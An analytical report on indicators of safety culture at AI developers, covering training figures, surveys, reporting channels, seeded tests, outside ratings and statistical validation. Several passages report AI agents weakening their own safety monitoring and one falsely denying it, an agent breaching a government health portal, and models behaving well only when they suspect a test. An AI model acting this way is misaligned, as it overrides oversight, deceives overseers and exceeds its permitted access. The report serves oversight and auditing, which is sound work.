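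Any training figure is of limited use in predicting launch decisions. Suppose a developer has 3,000 staff, ten of whom can approve a launch. If all ten skipped the safety course, the completion rate would fall by a third of a percentage point. An executive who cuts a month of testing to a week probably already knows the rule and is weighing the delay against a competitor's launch. Figures from training aimed at junior staff can't predict that decision.

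OpenAI has an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, that reviews test results and recommends how to respond. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that the company's leaders can also make decisions without the group. A log of how often they have done so would be better evidence about launches than the whole training database.

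Companies sometimes disclose facts of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers and includes a survey that the companies fill in themselves. OpenAI answered that outside testers had finished their safety tests only after broad use of the model inside the company. Google DeepMind said that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release, and that the summary in its model card had not mentioned them. Both answers concern company actions that an auditor could check by comparing two dates or two version numbers, though neither company was admitting to breaking a rule.

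### Comparing the candidates

Nobody has yet shown that any of the nine indicators below predicts conduct at an AI developer, so the evidence in the second column comes from other fields.

| Indicator | Evidence from other fields | Conduct it bears on | How to game it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | Did not predict phishing clicks | Almost none | Reminders, a shorter list of staff | Company, auditors |
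| Test score | Weak link with behaviour at work | Knowing what to report, and where | Retakes, shared answers, chatbots | Company, auditors |
| Anonymous survey | Modest links with later injuries and plant problems | Escalation | Pressure on staff, few replies | Company, sometimes regulators |
| Volume and handling of internal reports | More reports went with fewer later lawsuits | Escalation, incident reports | Logging trivia, closing cases early | Company, board |
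| Time to escalation and disclosure | Fast phishing reports can protect colleagues, little else | Escalation, incident reports | Starting the clock late | Company, with outsiders seeing only the end |
| Exceptions to the safety framework | Hardly any | Evaluations, monitoring | Rewriting the rule | Company, board, perhaps an outside reviewer |
| Overdue corrective actions | Oil companies track them, little proof of prediction | Any of the five, after a failure | Moving deadlines | Company, auditors |
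| Response to seeded tests | Secret checks gave a truer picture than announced ones | Whatever the test stages | Tip-offs, easy tests | Company, outside testers |
| Departures of safety staff | Indirect, from employee reviews | Executive decisions, loosely | Agreements that keep leavers quiet | Partly public |

Completion rates and test scores are useful for little beyond proving that staff heard the rule. A survey is probably the cheapest way to find a team that fears its manager, but surveys have modest predictive validity and depend on honest answers.

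Companies can measure escalation by how long warning signs take to reach someone who can act on them, but the average delay can mislead because it leaves out signs that never arrive. Suppose ten warning signs appear in a year. Eight reach such a person within a day, and two never reach anyone. The average delay is less than a day, which looks excellent. The share of all ten signs that arrived within a day is 80%, which counts the two failures. To find those failures, the company needs a second record, such as system logs or a later review of test results.

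A company can also wait to start the clock until its lawyers agree that an incident happened. To prevent this, it should record when the event occurred, when anyone first noticed, when a person with authority knew, and when the affected outsiders knew. A long delay between the event and its discovery suggests weak monitoring. A long delay before a person with authority knew points to a problem with staff and their managers, and a long delay after that, before outsiders knew, points to a problem with executives.

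Exceptions are among the few indicators that concern executives directly. An exception is a decision to go ahead without something the safety framework requires, such as a finished evaluation. A low count may mean that a company grants few exceptions, that it doesn't record them, or that it has changed the framework so that it needs fewer. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. Stelling and colleagues found that between February and August 2025, xAI often changed "would" to "may" in its framework and removed a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

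A company that changes "we will test" to "we may test" can skip the test without an exception. A board should therefore count rule changes as well as exceptions, and check how close to a launch each one came. Some changes will be sensible. Anthropic explained at length why it had removed its promise to pause unilaterally, which at least lets outsiders judge the reasons.

Overdue corrective actions are fixes that a company ordered after an incident or audit and has not finished on time. The percentage overdue shows whether the company acts on the problems it knows about. A manager can reduce it to zero by moving deadlines, so the company should measure lateness from the original deadline. Someone other than the person responsible for the fix should also confirm that it works. This measure does not cover problems that nobody has found.

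Departures are the easiest of these indicators for outsiders to notice, but also the hardest to interpret. Suppose a safety team of 50 normally loses 15% of its members a year (seven or eight people). By chance, it would lose 12 or more in about 6% of years. People also leave for more money or to start their own companies, and those who leave in protest may not be free to say so. The Future of Life Institute describes an arbitration ruling that bars a former Meta director from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Departures are therefore a poor basis for a score, though a cluster of them gives a board good reason to interview the people who left.

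### Anthropic's reporting channel

Anthropic has a policy for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the company could measure use of this reporting channel. According to its answers in the index, the version it released internally in February 2026 added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. AIWI explains that anonymous reports go through the hotline company NAVEX. It also stresses that this is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because other forms of misconduct fall under policies Anthropic has not published.

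Anthropic could count informal questions and formal reports, and record how many were anonymous, how long each took to get a reply and a decision, and whether anything changed as a result. It has promised its board quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance, so it presumably compiles part of this already.

The informal questions may be the most useful part. A researcher who wonders whether a rushed evaluation breaks the policy will probably want to ask before accusing anyone. Many questions and few formal reports would suggest that staff use the channel and that managers deal with problems early. If staff submit neither for a year, they may be raising concerns in meetings and chat instead, or they may have stopped raising them. An anonymous survey could help show which is happening.

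A channel limited to one policy will probably receive few reports, so a rise from four to eight would mean little. The board can learn more about how the company treats bad news by checking whether each reporter got a reply within a week and a reasoned decision within a month. It could also have an outsider send a test question, as Soltes did with corporate hotlines.

The Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies zero out of ten for measuring how well their reporting systems work. The score covers whether a company regularly tracks outcomes, delays, appeals, retaliation and the satisfaction of those who reported. The Institute also gives a zero when it finds no information, so some of the companies may track these things privately. It notes that other large companies, including Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens, publish whistleblowing statistics every year. An AI developer would therefore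 struggle to argue that it can't publish its own.

### Seeded tests beyond phishing

Real suspicious requests for access to model weights may come only once or twice a year, too rarely for a company to learn how its staff respond. A security team can stage 200 such requests as tests. If staff report 120, the reporting rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. With 20 tests the margin would be about 21 points, so a company won't learn much from one test a quarter.

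Simulated phishing emails are the familiar version, but a company could stage tests for most of the conduct it cares about:

- A contractor's account asks a researcher for a copy of some weights, "just for tonight".
- The security team leaves a fake password in shared code. It opens nothing and raises an alarm if anyone tries it, and the team times how long it takes someone to report it.
- Someone switches off monitoring on a harmless internal tool and waits for a colleague to notice.
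- An alarming invented result appears in the evaluation of a model that nobody plans to release.

In each case, a senior person has to know about the test and be able to stop it before a real decision depends on it. The company should tell staff that such tests happen, but not when. It should also avoid punishing people who fail, since workers who fear discipline report less.

The evidence for staged tests is encouraging but indirect. The secret observers in hospitals and Soltes, who sent messages to company hotlines, found problems that announced audits and written policies had not revealed. Neither study shows that people who pass a staged test behave better when the request is real.

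Staff also tell each other about the tests, so by a contractor's third odd request, everyone on the floor may be on alert. The first response in each team is therefore the most informative. A company could choose easy test scenarios before an audit, which is a reason to have an outside tester write them and keep them secret.

Many companies prefer drills. NVIDIA writes in its framework that it holds regular safety drills. Drills are worth having, but if staff know one is under way, it shows only what they can do when prompted.

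The situation that worries a board most, a researcher being told to skip an evaluation the night before a launch, is also the hardest to stage. To test whether the researcher would refuse, a manager would have to give a false instruction, and staff who found out might doubt the next real one. Executives are even harder to test, because there are few of them and they usually approve the tests. A company has to rely on records of their real decisions, such as exceptions, to judge their conduct.

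### What outside ratings of culture measure

Investors and regulators who can't see inside a company may turn to published ratings. Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. On the criterion that the company "has a strong risk culture", NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, while eight of the twelve scored 10% or less.

NVIDIA earned that mark with a passage about building risk awareness into daily work, "supported by ongoing training and open dialogue on ethical considerations". It also describes interviewing engineers for early signs of risk. Under the scoring rule, a framework gets credit for a commitment to a strong risk culture or for components of one, with "risk training" as the first example. A mark of 75% means that the text addresses the criterion well and in substantial detail. The mark doesn't depend on how many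 people took the training or whether it changed what they did.

NVIDIA scored 10% on the neighbouring criterion, a strong speak-up culture, because it mentions communication channels without saying whether they protect the people who use them. Taken literally, the two labels would mean that NVIDIA has an excellent risk culture even though its staff may be afraid to mention risks.

Two other companies scored 50% on risk culture. Anthropic earned its score for the security training in its old policy. It has since rewritten that policy, so it might now score lower under the same rule even if every employee still takes the same course. xAI earned its score for saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI.

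Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess only whether a commitment is present, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. They also note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share evaluation results. The study is a careful and useful guide to what companies have promised, but a company could mislead readers by quoting "75% on risk culture" without explaining the scoring rule.

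The Future of Life Institute uses a wider range of evidence. Its governance grade draws on a company's legal structure, how much of its whistleblowing policy is public, the quality of that policy, and, as the only evidence about conduct, how it has treated people who speak up.

The institute scores the quality of the policy on 29 items, each from 0 to 10. One item is regular training on the reporting system, ideally with some measure of whether the training works. Meta scored 10 on this item and the other eight companies scored 0. Yet the index's reviewers criticised Meta most sharply for its record, citing its enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement and other cases of suppressing dissent. One company can't prove a pattern, but full marks for training did not guarantee good treatment of critics in this case.

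The record of past cases is closer to what a board wants to know, but it covers only cases that reached the press or a court. One entry concerns a Google sales employee who alleged retaliation after reporting a manager's sexual misconduct. A London tribunal later dismissed all three of her claims, and the case had nothing to do with AI safety. The institute found no cases for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and its reviewers disagreed about how to treat that. As with a hotline that receives no reports, the lack of cases could mean that nothing went wrong or that problems went unreported.

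The institute's description of good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. This is reasonable to ask for, but the 70% figure is a judgement, since the nuclear researchers found no established threshold for a healthy culture.

Most questions in the company survey are about what a company's policies contain. Five of the nine developers replied, and for the first time since the first edition, xAI did not take part. The institute says it can't verify the answers independently. It also acknowledges that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture.

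The table compares the two ratings for the five developers with the best-known models.

| Developer | Risk culture (Stelling and colleagues) | Speak-up culture (Stelling and colleagues) | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 (Future of Life Institute) | Governance grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 90% | 5.7 | B |
| OpenAI | 10% | 25% | 5.4 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 0% | 5.6 | C− |
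| Meta | 0% | 0% | 4.7 | D+ |
| xAI | 50% | 75% | 1.0 | F |

xAI does well on speaking up in one rating and very badly in the other. Stelling and colleagues gave it credit for promising whistleblower protections in its framework, while the Future of Life Institute looked for 29 features of a working policy and found few. Google DeepMind has the opposite problem. It scored nothing for speak-up culture in its framework, but Google's code of conduct and the company's survey answers earned it a respectable 5.6. The two teams read different documents at different times, which explains much of the disagreement.

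Neither team compared its ratings with what the companies did afterwards, so a regulator has no good reason to use either rating as a forecast. The ratings are more useful for finding clear promises, which California can enforce.

### Three cases from 2026

Three events from 2026 show which indicators would have detected a problem. The events can't validate any of those indicators, because all three became news and nobody has a comparable list of failures that didn't make the news.

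In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay was at least nine weeks. California's law allows 15 days to report most incidents, although it may not cover a breach like this one.

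Neither a training figure nor OpenAI's documents would have revealed anything about the delay. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, which stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, that it had formal incident plans, escalation thresholds and on-call staff, with the goal of responding "in a rapid, coordinated way". Those plans may have worked well inside the company while the notice to Australia lagged, but the total delay doesn't show whether they did. The company needs better monitoring if staff took two months to notice the breach, but a different rule about who tells the victims if executives knew in June.

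In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. A log of changes to the monitoring settings could reveal such behaviour, provided the agents can't edit the log. Asking an agent what it did is self-report, and is no more reliable than asking nurses about their hand hygiene.

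OpenAI published these cases itself, so a regulator who ranked developers by their published incidents could easily reward a developer that had never looked for any.

In the third case, Axios (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer think their strongest internal models can be safely released. Even an exact percentage of employees with this view would be hard to interpret, because someone who thinks a model is dangerous may work for a company that listens carefully to such worries. A survey should therefore also cover whether employees had raised the concern internally and what happened next.

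The answers would be more useful if compared with the reporting records. If 40% of staff had serious doubts and the internal channel had received only two reports, most of those doubts would not be reaching the channel. At Anthropic, this would not necessarily mean the published channel had failed, because it is for breaches of one policy, and doubts about an unreleased model may not amount to a breach. The board would therefore need another way to hear them.

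### Agents without training records

AI agents now write much of the code at the leading developers and do a growing share of the research, but they aren't listed in the learning management system. Training completion rates therefore cover a shrinking share of the actions that could leak a password or turn off a monitoring system. A company could reach 100% completion while agents with broad permissions did most of the risky work.

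Staff still choose what the agents may do, so the company can measure some human conduct. It could record how often people give an agent more access than its task needs, and whether anyone reads the alerts from its monitors. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its monitoring system reviews all standard internal use of its coding agents and flags actions that may go against the user's intentions or company policy. A company could sensibly report to its board the share of alerts that a person investigates within a day and the share of agent activity that falls outside the "standard" uses.

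Seeded tests are much cheaper to run on agents than on staff. A company can give agents the same staged opportunity to weaken a safeguard a thousand times overnight, and the agents won't warn one another. The company has to repeat the tests for each new model, because the results apply only to the version tested. Models may also notice that they are being tested, and Meta had the outside firm Apollo Research check its latest model for this ability. An agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test would produce misleadingly good results, as hospital staff do when they know an auditor is watching. To detect this, the company would have to compare the test results with logs of the agent's ordinary work.

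## How to validate an indicator

A developer that wants to rely on one of these indicators needs to test whether it predicts later conduct. Employers have tested hiring exams this way for decades, and most of their method applies here.

The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), adopted by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and other federal agencies, sets out rules for validating employment tests. If a test screens out one sex or ethnic group more than another, the employer must show that it is relevant to the job, for instance because scores correlate with important parts of job performance. The test's name, its reputation, the seller's credentials and the number of companies that use it do not count as evidence. If the test disadvantages a group, employers should also generally avoid basing decisions on knowledge that people pick up in a brief orientation,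 which is the sort of knowledge most compliance quizzes test.

The guidelines may be rescinded. The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that they were unlawful, and OPM, the agency that oversees federal hiring, removed references to them from its regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House. According to Mondaq, the Justice Department objected that the guidelines require far more validation than the Civil Rights Act does, which is an objection about discrimination law and not about the statistics. Psychologists have their own standard, SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), which the American Psychological Association has approved.

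### The procedure

Suppose a developer with 40 teams of 50 people surveys its staff on how comfortable they are raising concerns. It wants to know whether a team's score predicts how well the team escalates warning signs.

1. Fix the criterion and the time window. The developer might choose the share of planted warning signs that each team reports within a day, from February to July. A longer window would collect more events, but the January survey would go out of date.

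2. Write down the expected relation before anyone sees the outcomes. The plan should give the direction, the smallest correlation that would be useful, and the treatment of teams with few replies. A company that hasn't committed itself to a direction can present either a rise or a fall in internal reports as good news. It can also keep trying until something works. Nine worthless indicators and five kinds of conduct allow 45 comparisons, with about a 90% chance of at least one "significant" result (1 − 0.95⁴⁵, treating the comparisons as independent). An outsider should hold a dated copy of the plan.

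3. Measure the indicator before the window opens, and save the figures as they stand. Later corrections go in a separate file.

4. Have people who don't know the scores record the outcomes. Otherwise the scores could contaminate the criterion. EEOC requires employers to guard against this when they validate hiring tests. Software can spoil the record too. In the UC San Diego Health trial, Microsoft's mail system followed links in some of the test emails, and Ho and colleagues had to remove those visits so that they didn't count as employees' clicks. At an AI developer, an agent that reads someone's messages might report a planted warning before the person has seen it.

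5. Compare the indicator with a simple baseline, such as how well each team reported warnings last year.

6. Test the indicator again on later data. If a company tries 20 worthless indicators on 40 teams, the best of them will typically show a correlation of about 0.34 (ignoring the sign), which would look like a discovery. The following year its correlation would probably be near zero.

7. Set in advance the result that would retire the indicator. The developer might drop the survey if its correlation with reporting fails to reach significance two years running.

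The baseline in step 5 can make a respectable indicator look unnecessary. Suppose last year's reporting correlates at 0.40 with this year's, the survey correlates at 0.30 with this year's reporting, and the survey and last year's reporting correlate at 0.50 with each other. The formula for the share of variation that two predictors explain together is:

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²) = (0.16 + 0.09 − 0.12) / 0.75 = 0.173

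The square root is 0.42, so adding the survey raises the correlation from 0.40 to 0.42. The developer could make almost the same forecast from its records alone, though it may have other reasons to survey staff.

The retirement rule in step 7 also involves a trade-off between removing worthless indicators and keeping weak but useful ones. With 40 teams, a worthless indicator would fail in both years about 90% of the time, and an indicator with a true correlation of 0.43 only about 4% of the time. But one with a true correlation of 0.24, about as strong as the link between safety climate and later injuries, would fail in both years nearly half the time. A developer that doesn't want to lose such an indicator needs more teams or a rule that allows more time. It still needs some rule, because otherwise an indicator can stay "pending validation" indefinitely. The EEOC lets employers use a test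 before its validation is complete only if they already have substantial evidence of its validity and, where feasible, a study under way.

A board will probably learn more about the results from a table of frequencies than from a correlation. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a report on how the American military could validate its entrance tests, gives an invented example with 400 people.

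| Test score | People | Unacceptable performance | Superior performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 47% | 2% |
| Middle | 200 | 8% | 8% |
| High | 100 | 2% | 15% |

The correlation here is 0.40, which the National Research Council considers unremarkable for a hiring test. The table shows that a low score is a serious warning, but also that more than half of the low scorers did acceptable work.

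### Choosing a design

The right design depends on whether the company wants to know what an indicator predicts or what a course changes.

| Design | When it fits | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A new course or reminder that some staff can do without for a while | Whether scores predict who behaves well |
| Staggered rollout across teams | A change that everyone will get eventually | Effects that appear after the last team has started |
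| Forecasting later events | Surveys, reporting figures, exceptions, test scores | Whether raising the score would improve conduct |
| Comparing groups known to differ | A quick, cheap check before a longer study | Whether the indicator works in advance |

Randomly assigning people to either take a course or go untrained, as UC San Diego Health did, is the best way to find out whether the course changes conduct. It can also reveal a bad indicator, such as a quiz score that rises while conduct stays the same.

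Withholding a course on model weights from half the staff for a year may be unacceptable. The company can instead stagger the rollout. Each quarter, ten of the 40 teams, drawn by lot, start the course, and the company compares them with the teams still waiting. A frightening news story in March would affect both groups, so the company wouldn't mistake the story's effect for the course's. Garrett and Mitchell recommend such internal experiments partly because they cost less than launching a whole programme and then finding that it doesn't work.

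The seven steps use a forecasting design, which suits most of the candidate indicators. Forecasting takes at least as long as the time window, so it is awkward at a company that reorganises twice a year.

Comparing the survey scores of teams whose behaviour is already known takes weeks. Suppose an outside review has found that five teams skipped evaluations and five did not. If the two groups have similar scores, the developer has little reason to spend a year testing whether scores forecast behaviour, though a comparison of ten teams could easily miss a modest difference. If the scores differ, the bad review may have lowered the scores of the teams that skipped evaluations.

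Research on hiring offers some support for quick studies. Schmitt, Gooding and colleagues (1984) reviewed validation studies published between 1964 and 1982 and found that testing current staff gave roughly the same correlations as testing people and waiting to see how they performed. This finding is less reassuring for surveys, because past events can influence survey answers more easily than ability test scores.

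### How many people, tests and teams

A study that is too small will probably find nothing even if the indicator works, and the company may then wrongly discard it. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size the study's power, and 80% is the usual minimum. To compare two failure rates, p₁ and p₂, each group needs this many people:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

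The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. If a course cuts failures in simulated phishing tests from 10% to 8%, n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.0004, or about 3,200 people per group. Larger differences are much easier to detect. Before their trial, Ho and colleagues calculated that 2,095 people per group would give 90% power to find a difference of five percentage points, or 2,693 after allowing for several comparisons. They had about 3,950.

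Few AI developers have 6,400 staff to spare for an experiment, but they can test the same people repeatedly. Repeated tests of one person carry less information than single tests of different people, because someone who fails once is more likely to fail again. With n people, k tests each and a correlation of ρ between one person's results, the effective sample is:

n × k / [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

For 1,000 people per group, eight tests each and a correlation of 0.1, this gives an effective sample of 8,000 / 1.7, or about 4,700 per group, which is more than enough. A correlation of 0.1 is realistic for clicks on phishing links, judging by the records that Hydari and colleagues analysed. For reporting, the correlation in the same records was nearly 0.4, which would reduce the effective sample to only about 2,100 per group. More tests could not raise it above n / ρ, or 2,500 here, so the company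 would need more people.

Assigning whole teams to a course also reduces the effective sample size, because colleagues behave alike. The same formula applies, with team size in place of the number of tests. If the correlation between teammates is only 0.02, the divisor for teams of 50 is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, so 20 teams (1,000 people) provide about as much information as 505 people assigned individually. Halfway through the rollout, with one test per person, the developer could reliably detect a fall in the failure rate from 10% to about 5%, but not to 8%.

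When the company correlates a team's score with the team's conduct, the sample is the number of teams, however many people answered the survey. The smallest correlation that n teams can reveal with 80% power is:

r = tanh[(1.96 + 0.84) / √(n − 3)]

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which any spreadsheet can calculate. A study of forty teams can reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.43 or more. A regulator comparing nine companies can reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.82 or more, far above any found in the larger studies of safety surveys. The regulator would need about 134 companies to reliably detect a correlation of 0.24.

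Unreliable measurement makes matters worse, because it shrinks the correlation that a study can observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the indicator × reliability of the criterion)

In the nuclear survey, a site's average for willingness to raise concerns had a reliability of 0.51. If a developer's survey and its record of planted warnings each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as 0.25, and the developer will need about 120 teams to detect it. A developer with only 40 teams would do better to plant more warnings in each team than to run more statistical tests on the same data, because more warnings make the record more reliable.

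A run of perfect results also has limits. If staff pass n seeded tests without a single failure, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 60 passes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 4.9%, at 95% confidence. To bring that limit below 1%, the company needs 299 passes in a row. These figures assume independent tests, and 60 tests on the same ten people would allow a higher rate. They also apply only to the kind of situation tested.

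### When the outcome is a rare catastrophe

Nobody can validate an indicator against catastrophes that haven't happened. Suppose nine developers operate for five years without a catastrophe. By the formula above, each could face a risk of 6% a year. If the true risk were 1% a year at each company, the chance of five years without a catastrophe would be 64%, and the chance of at least one in the following ten years would be about 60%. A good record so far is therefore compatible with a risk that hardly anyone would accept.

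In 1949 the psychologist Robert Thorndike called the complete final goal of a selection or training programme its "ultimate criterion", a term the National Research Council also uses. Any practical measure only approximates it. For an AI developer's safety programme, the ultimate criterion might be that no model causes a catastrophe. The company can work backwards from there to events that happen often enough to count. For example, before a thief could copy a model's weights, someone would probably have to grant unnecessary access, colleagues would have to ignore an odd request, and monitoring would have to miss a large transfer. The company can record each of these failures separately and test its indicators against them.

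Near misses are the most tempting substitute, but there are two problems with them. The count depends on what staff report, so the company should use system logs where it can. And an indicator that predicts near misses may not predict catastrophes. Suppose an indicator correlates at 0.5 with near misses, and near misses correlate at 0.3 with catastrophes. If the indicator has no other connection with catastrophes, its correlation with them is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. But the only mathematical limits on it are these:

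r₁r₂ ± √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)] = 0.15 ± 0.83

So the correlation could be anywhere from −0.68 to 0.98. A negative value could occur in practice, because a company that puts all its inspectors onto the common failures may take them away from the rare ones. Similarly, BP watched its injury rate while the risk of an explosion at Texas City went unnoticed.

A developer should state the untested step explicitly. It might write, "We assume that teams that report planted warnings would also report an early sign of a catastrophe, and that managers would act on it in time. We have tested neither assumption." A board can then debate whether the assumptions are plausible and look for cases in other industries where similar ones failed.

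Pooling data across developers helps validate indicators against outcomes less severe than a catastrophe. Nine companies with 40 teams each have 360 teams in total, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.15 if the analysis compares each team with others at the same company. The EEOC encourages employers to run such joint studies, and doesn't expect each participant to repeat the work unless its own circumstances are likely to change the result. The nuclear survey used the same questions at nearly every operating site in the United States. In Britain, the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, began asking staff at its member firms a common set of questions in 2016 so that each firm could compare itself with the others.

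AI developers may be reluctant to show each other their failures. The mandatory reports that Garrett and Mitchell propose could help. They model these on the confidential form that American employers use to report the make-up of their workforce to the government. Companies would disclose their methods, the outcomes they measured and summary results, without details of individual incidents. They could choose their own methods, but would face penalties for not filing or for lying. Pooling results from AI developers would also require the form to set common definitions, such as what counts as a skipped evaluation.

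### Goodhart's law

An indicator that passes all these tests may stop working once people have a reason to raise it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical patterns tend to collapse when governments use them for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Tying bonuses to an indicator can weaken its correlation with conduct, as a simple model shows. Suppose a team's survey score is the sum of its real conduct, with a variance of 1, and luck, with a variance of 3. The correlation between score and conduct is 1 / √(1 + 3) = 0.5. The company then ties managers' bonuses to the score. Some managers coach their teams on the right answers and others don't, which adds a variance of 5 unrelated to conduct. The correlation falls to 1 / √(1 + 3 + 5) = 0.33. If the managers with the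 worst teams coach hardest, it can fall to zero or below. Coaching also raises average scores, so conduct appears to the board to be improving.

Tying an indicator to pay, certification or regulation puts pressure on a developer to report a good score. A developer that needs 70% of staff to feel comfortable raising concerns will find a way to report 70%. Scores may then bunch just above the threshold, which causes range restriction even if nobody cheats. Schmitt and colleagues found lower correlations in studies where the employer had already used the test to choose staff, and range restriction is a likely reason. A validation study done before an indicator affected bonuses is therefore weak evidence once it does, and the company should repeat the study whenever the stakes change. The EEOC applies a similar principle to hiring tests, where evidence that justifies using a test as pass or fail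 may not justify using it to rank people.

Some safeguards slow the decay:

- Keep a second measure that earns nobody anything. If the share of staff who say they are comfortable rises from 70% to 85% while teams go on reporting 60% of planted warnings, the survey has probably stopped working.
- Rotate the questions and scenarios by drawing them from a larger pool. This makes it harder to compare one year with the next, so a few questions should stay the same.
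- Make some checks without notice. Garrett and Mitchell think random audits may also deter misconduct, provided staff know that they happen but can't tell when.
- Give the raw data to an outside custodian, such as an auditor or a university, as the company collects it. The company then can't quietly remove latecomers from the training log or lose a bad month.

Unannounced tests also become less reliable if staff learn to recognise them. Garrett and Mitchell describe how the Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, handled this when it mixed invented cases into its fingerprint examiners' work. An examiner who correctly guessed that a case was a test got a Starbucks card, and one who guessed wrong paid the chief executive a dollar. The laboratory soon learned what gave the tests away and could fix it. An AI developer could do the same, but it should reward a correct guess only after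 the employee has reported the event as if it were real.

### Testing staff without losing their trust

Staff can't agree to each covert test in advance without spoiling it, but they can know that tests take place. At UC San Diego Health, employees knew about the simulated phishing emails but not the dates, and the hospital assured them that the results would not affect their employment. The university researchers received only anonymised records. These protections are a sensible minimum for tests that use planted warnings or fake requests for access. A company that promises that results won't affect employment can't later use them to decide who may handle model weights.

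Even when they are told about tests in advance, people may feel their employer is trying to catch them out. Garrett and Mitchell suggest explaining that the tests check the company's controls and training, and describing what could happen if those failed. If the law requires the tests, the company can say that too. Staff will believe the explanation more readily if executives also take part and the company publishes its own failures, such as a reported warning that nobody read. The company should also tell people afterwards what the test was, and avoid baits that play on fears about pay or redundancy.

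Frequent tests can weaken the response to real events. If staff receive 200 planted requests for model weights in a year and two genuine ones, 99% of these requests are tests, and an engineer who dismisses one as "probably a test" will nearly always be right. So reporting has to take seconds, and the security team has to treat every report as real until it has checked. If a test uses an invented evaluation result, a worried researcher might take it to California's Attorney General before anyone explains that it was invented, and would be right to do so on the evidence they had. The people running the test need to watch for that and step in early, without discouraging the researcher from doing the same next time.

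Validating a survey requires linking answers to conduct, which anonymity prevents. An outside custodian can link them by team and give the company only the result. If the custodian also uses personal codes to follow people from year to year, the survey is confidential but not anonymous, and staff should know that before they answer.

Readers can sometimes work out a small group's withheld results from other published figures. Suppose a department of 12 has a team of nine and a team of three, and the company publishes results only for groups of at least five. It reports that nine of the 12 people in the department are comfortable speaking up, including all nine in the larger team. Anyone can subtract and see that none of the three people in the smaller team said they were comfortable. The company therefore has to withhold the larger team's figure as well.

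A strict minimum group size can also hide results from the team that matters most, since the group that judges whether a model is safe to release may have only six members. It's better to have someone outside the company interview them and tell the board about any serious problem in general terms. With so few people, their manager may still guess who spoke, and the interviewer should tell them this before the interview.

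### What an auditor should ask

When a developer presents an indicator as evidence of safe conduct, an auditor should ask:

- What recorded conduct does it predict, over what period, and did the people who recorded that conduct know the scores?
- Where is the dated plan, and which other indicators did you try?
- How many people, teams and events did you study, and how large an effect could you have missed?
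- Does the indicator predict better than last year's record of the same conduct, and did it do so again on later data?
- Whose pay, promotion or certificate has depended on it since you tested it?
- Who is missing from the figure, including people who didn't reply, contractors, executives and AI agents?
- Who holds the raw data, and could you have changed it?
- What are you assuming when you go from this conduct to a catastrophe?
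- What result would make you stop using it?
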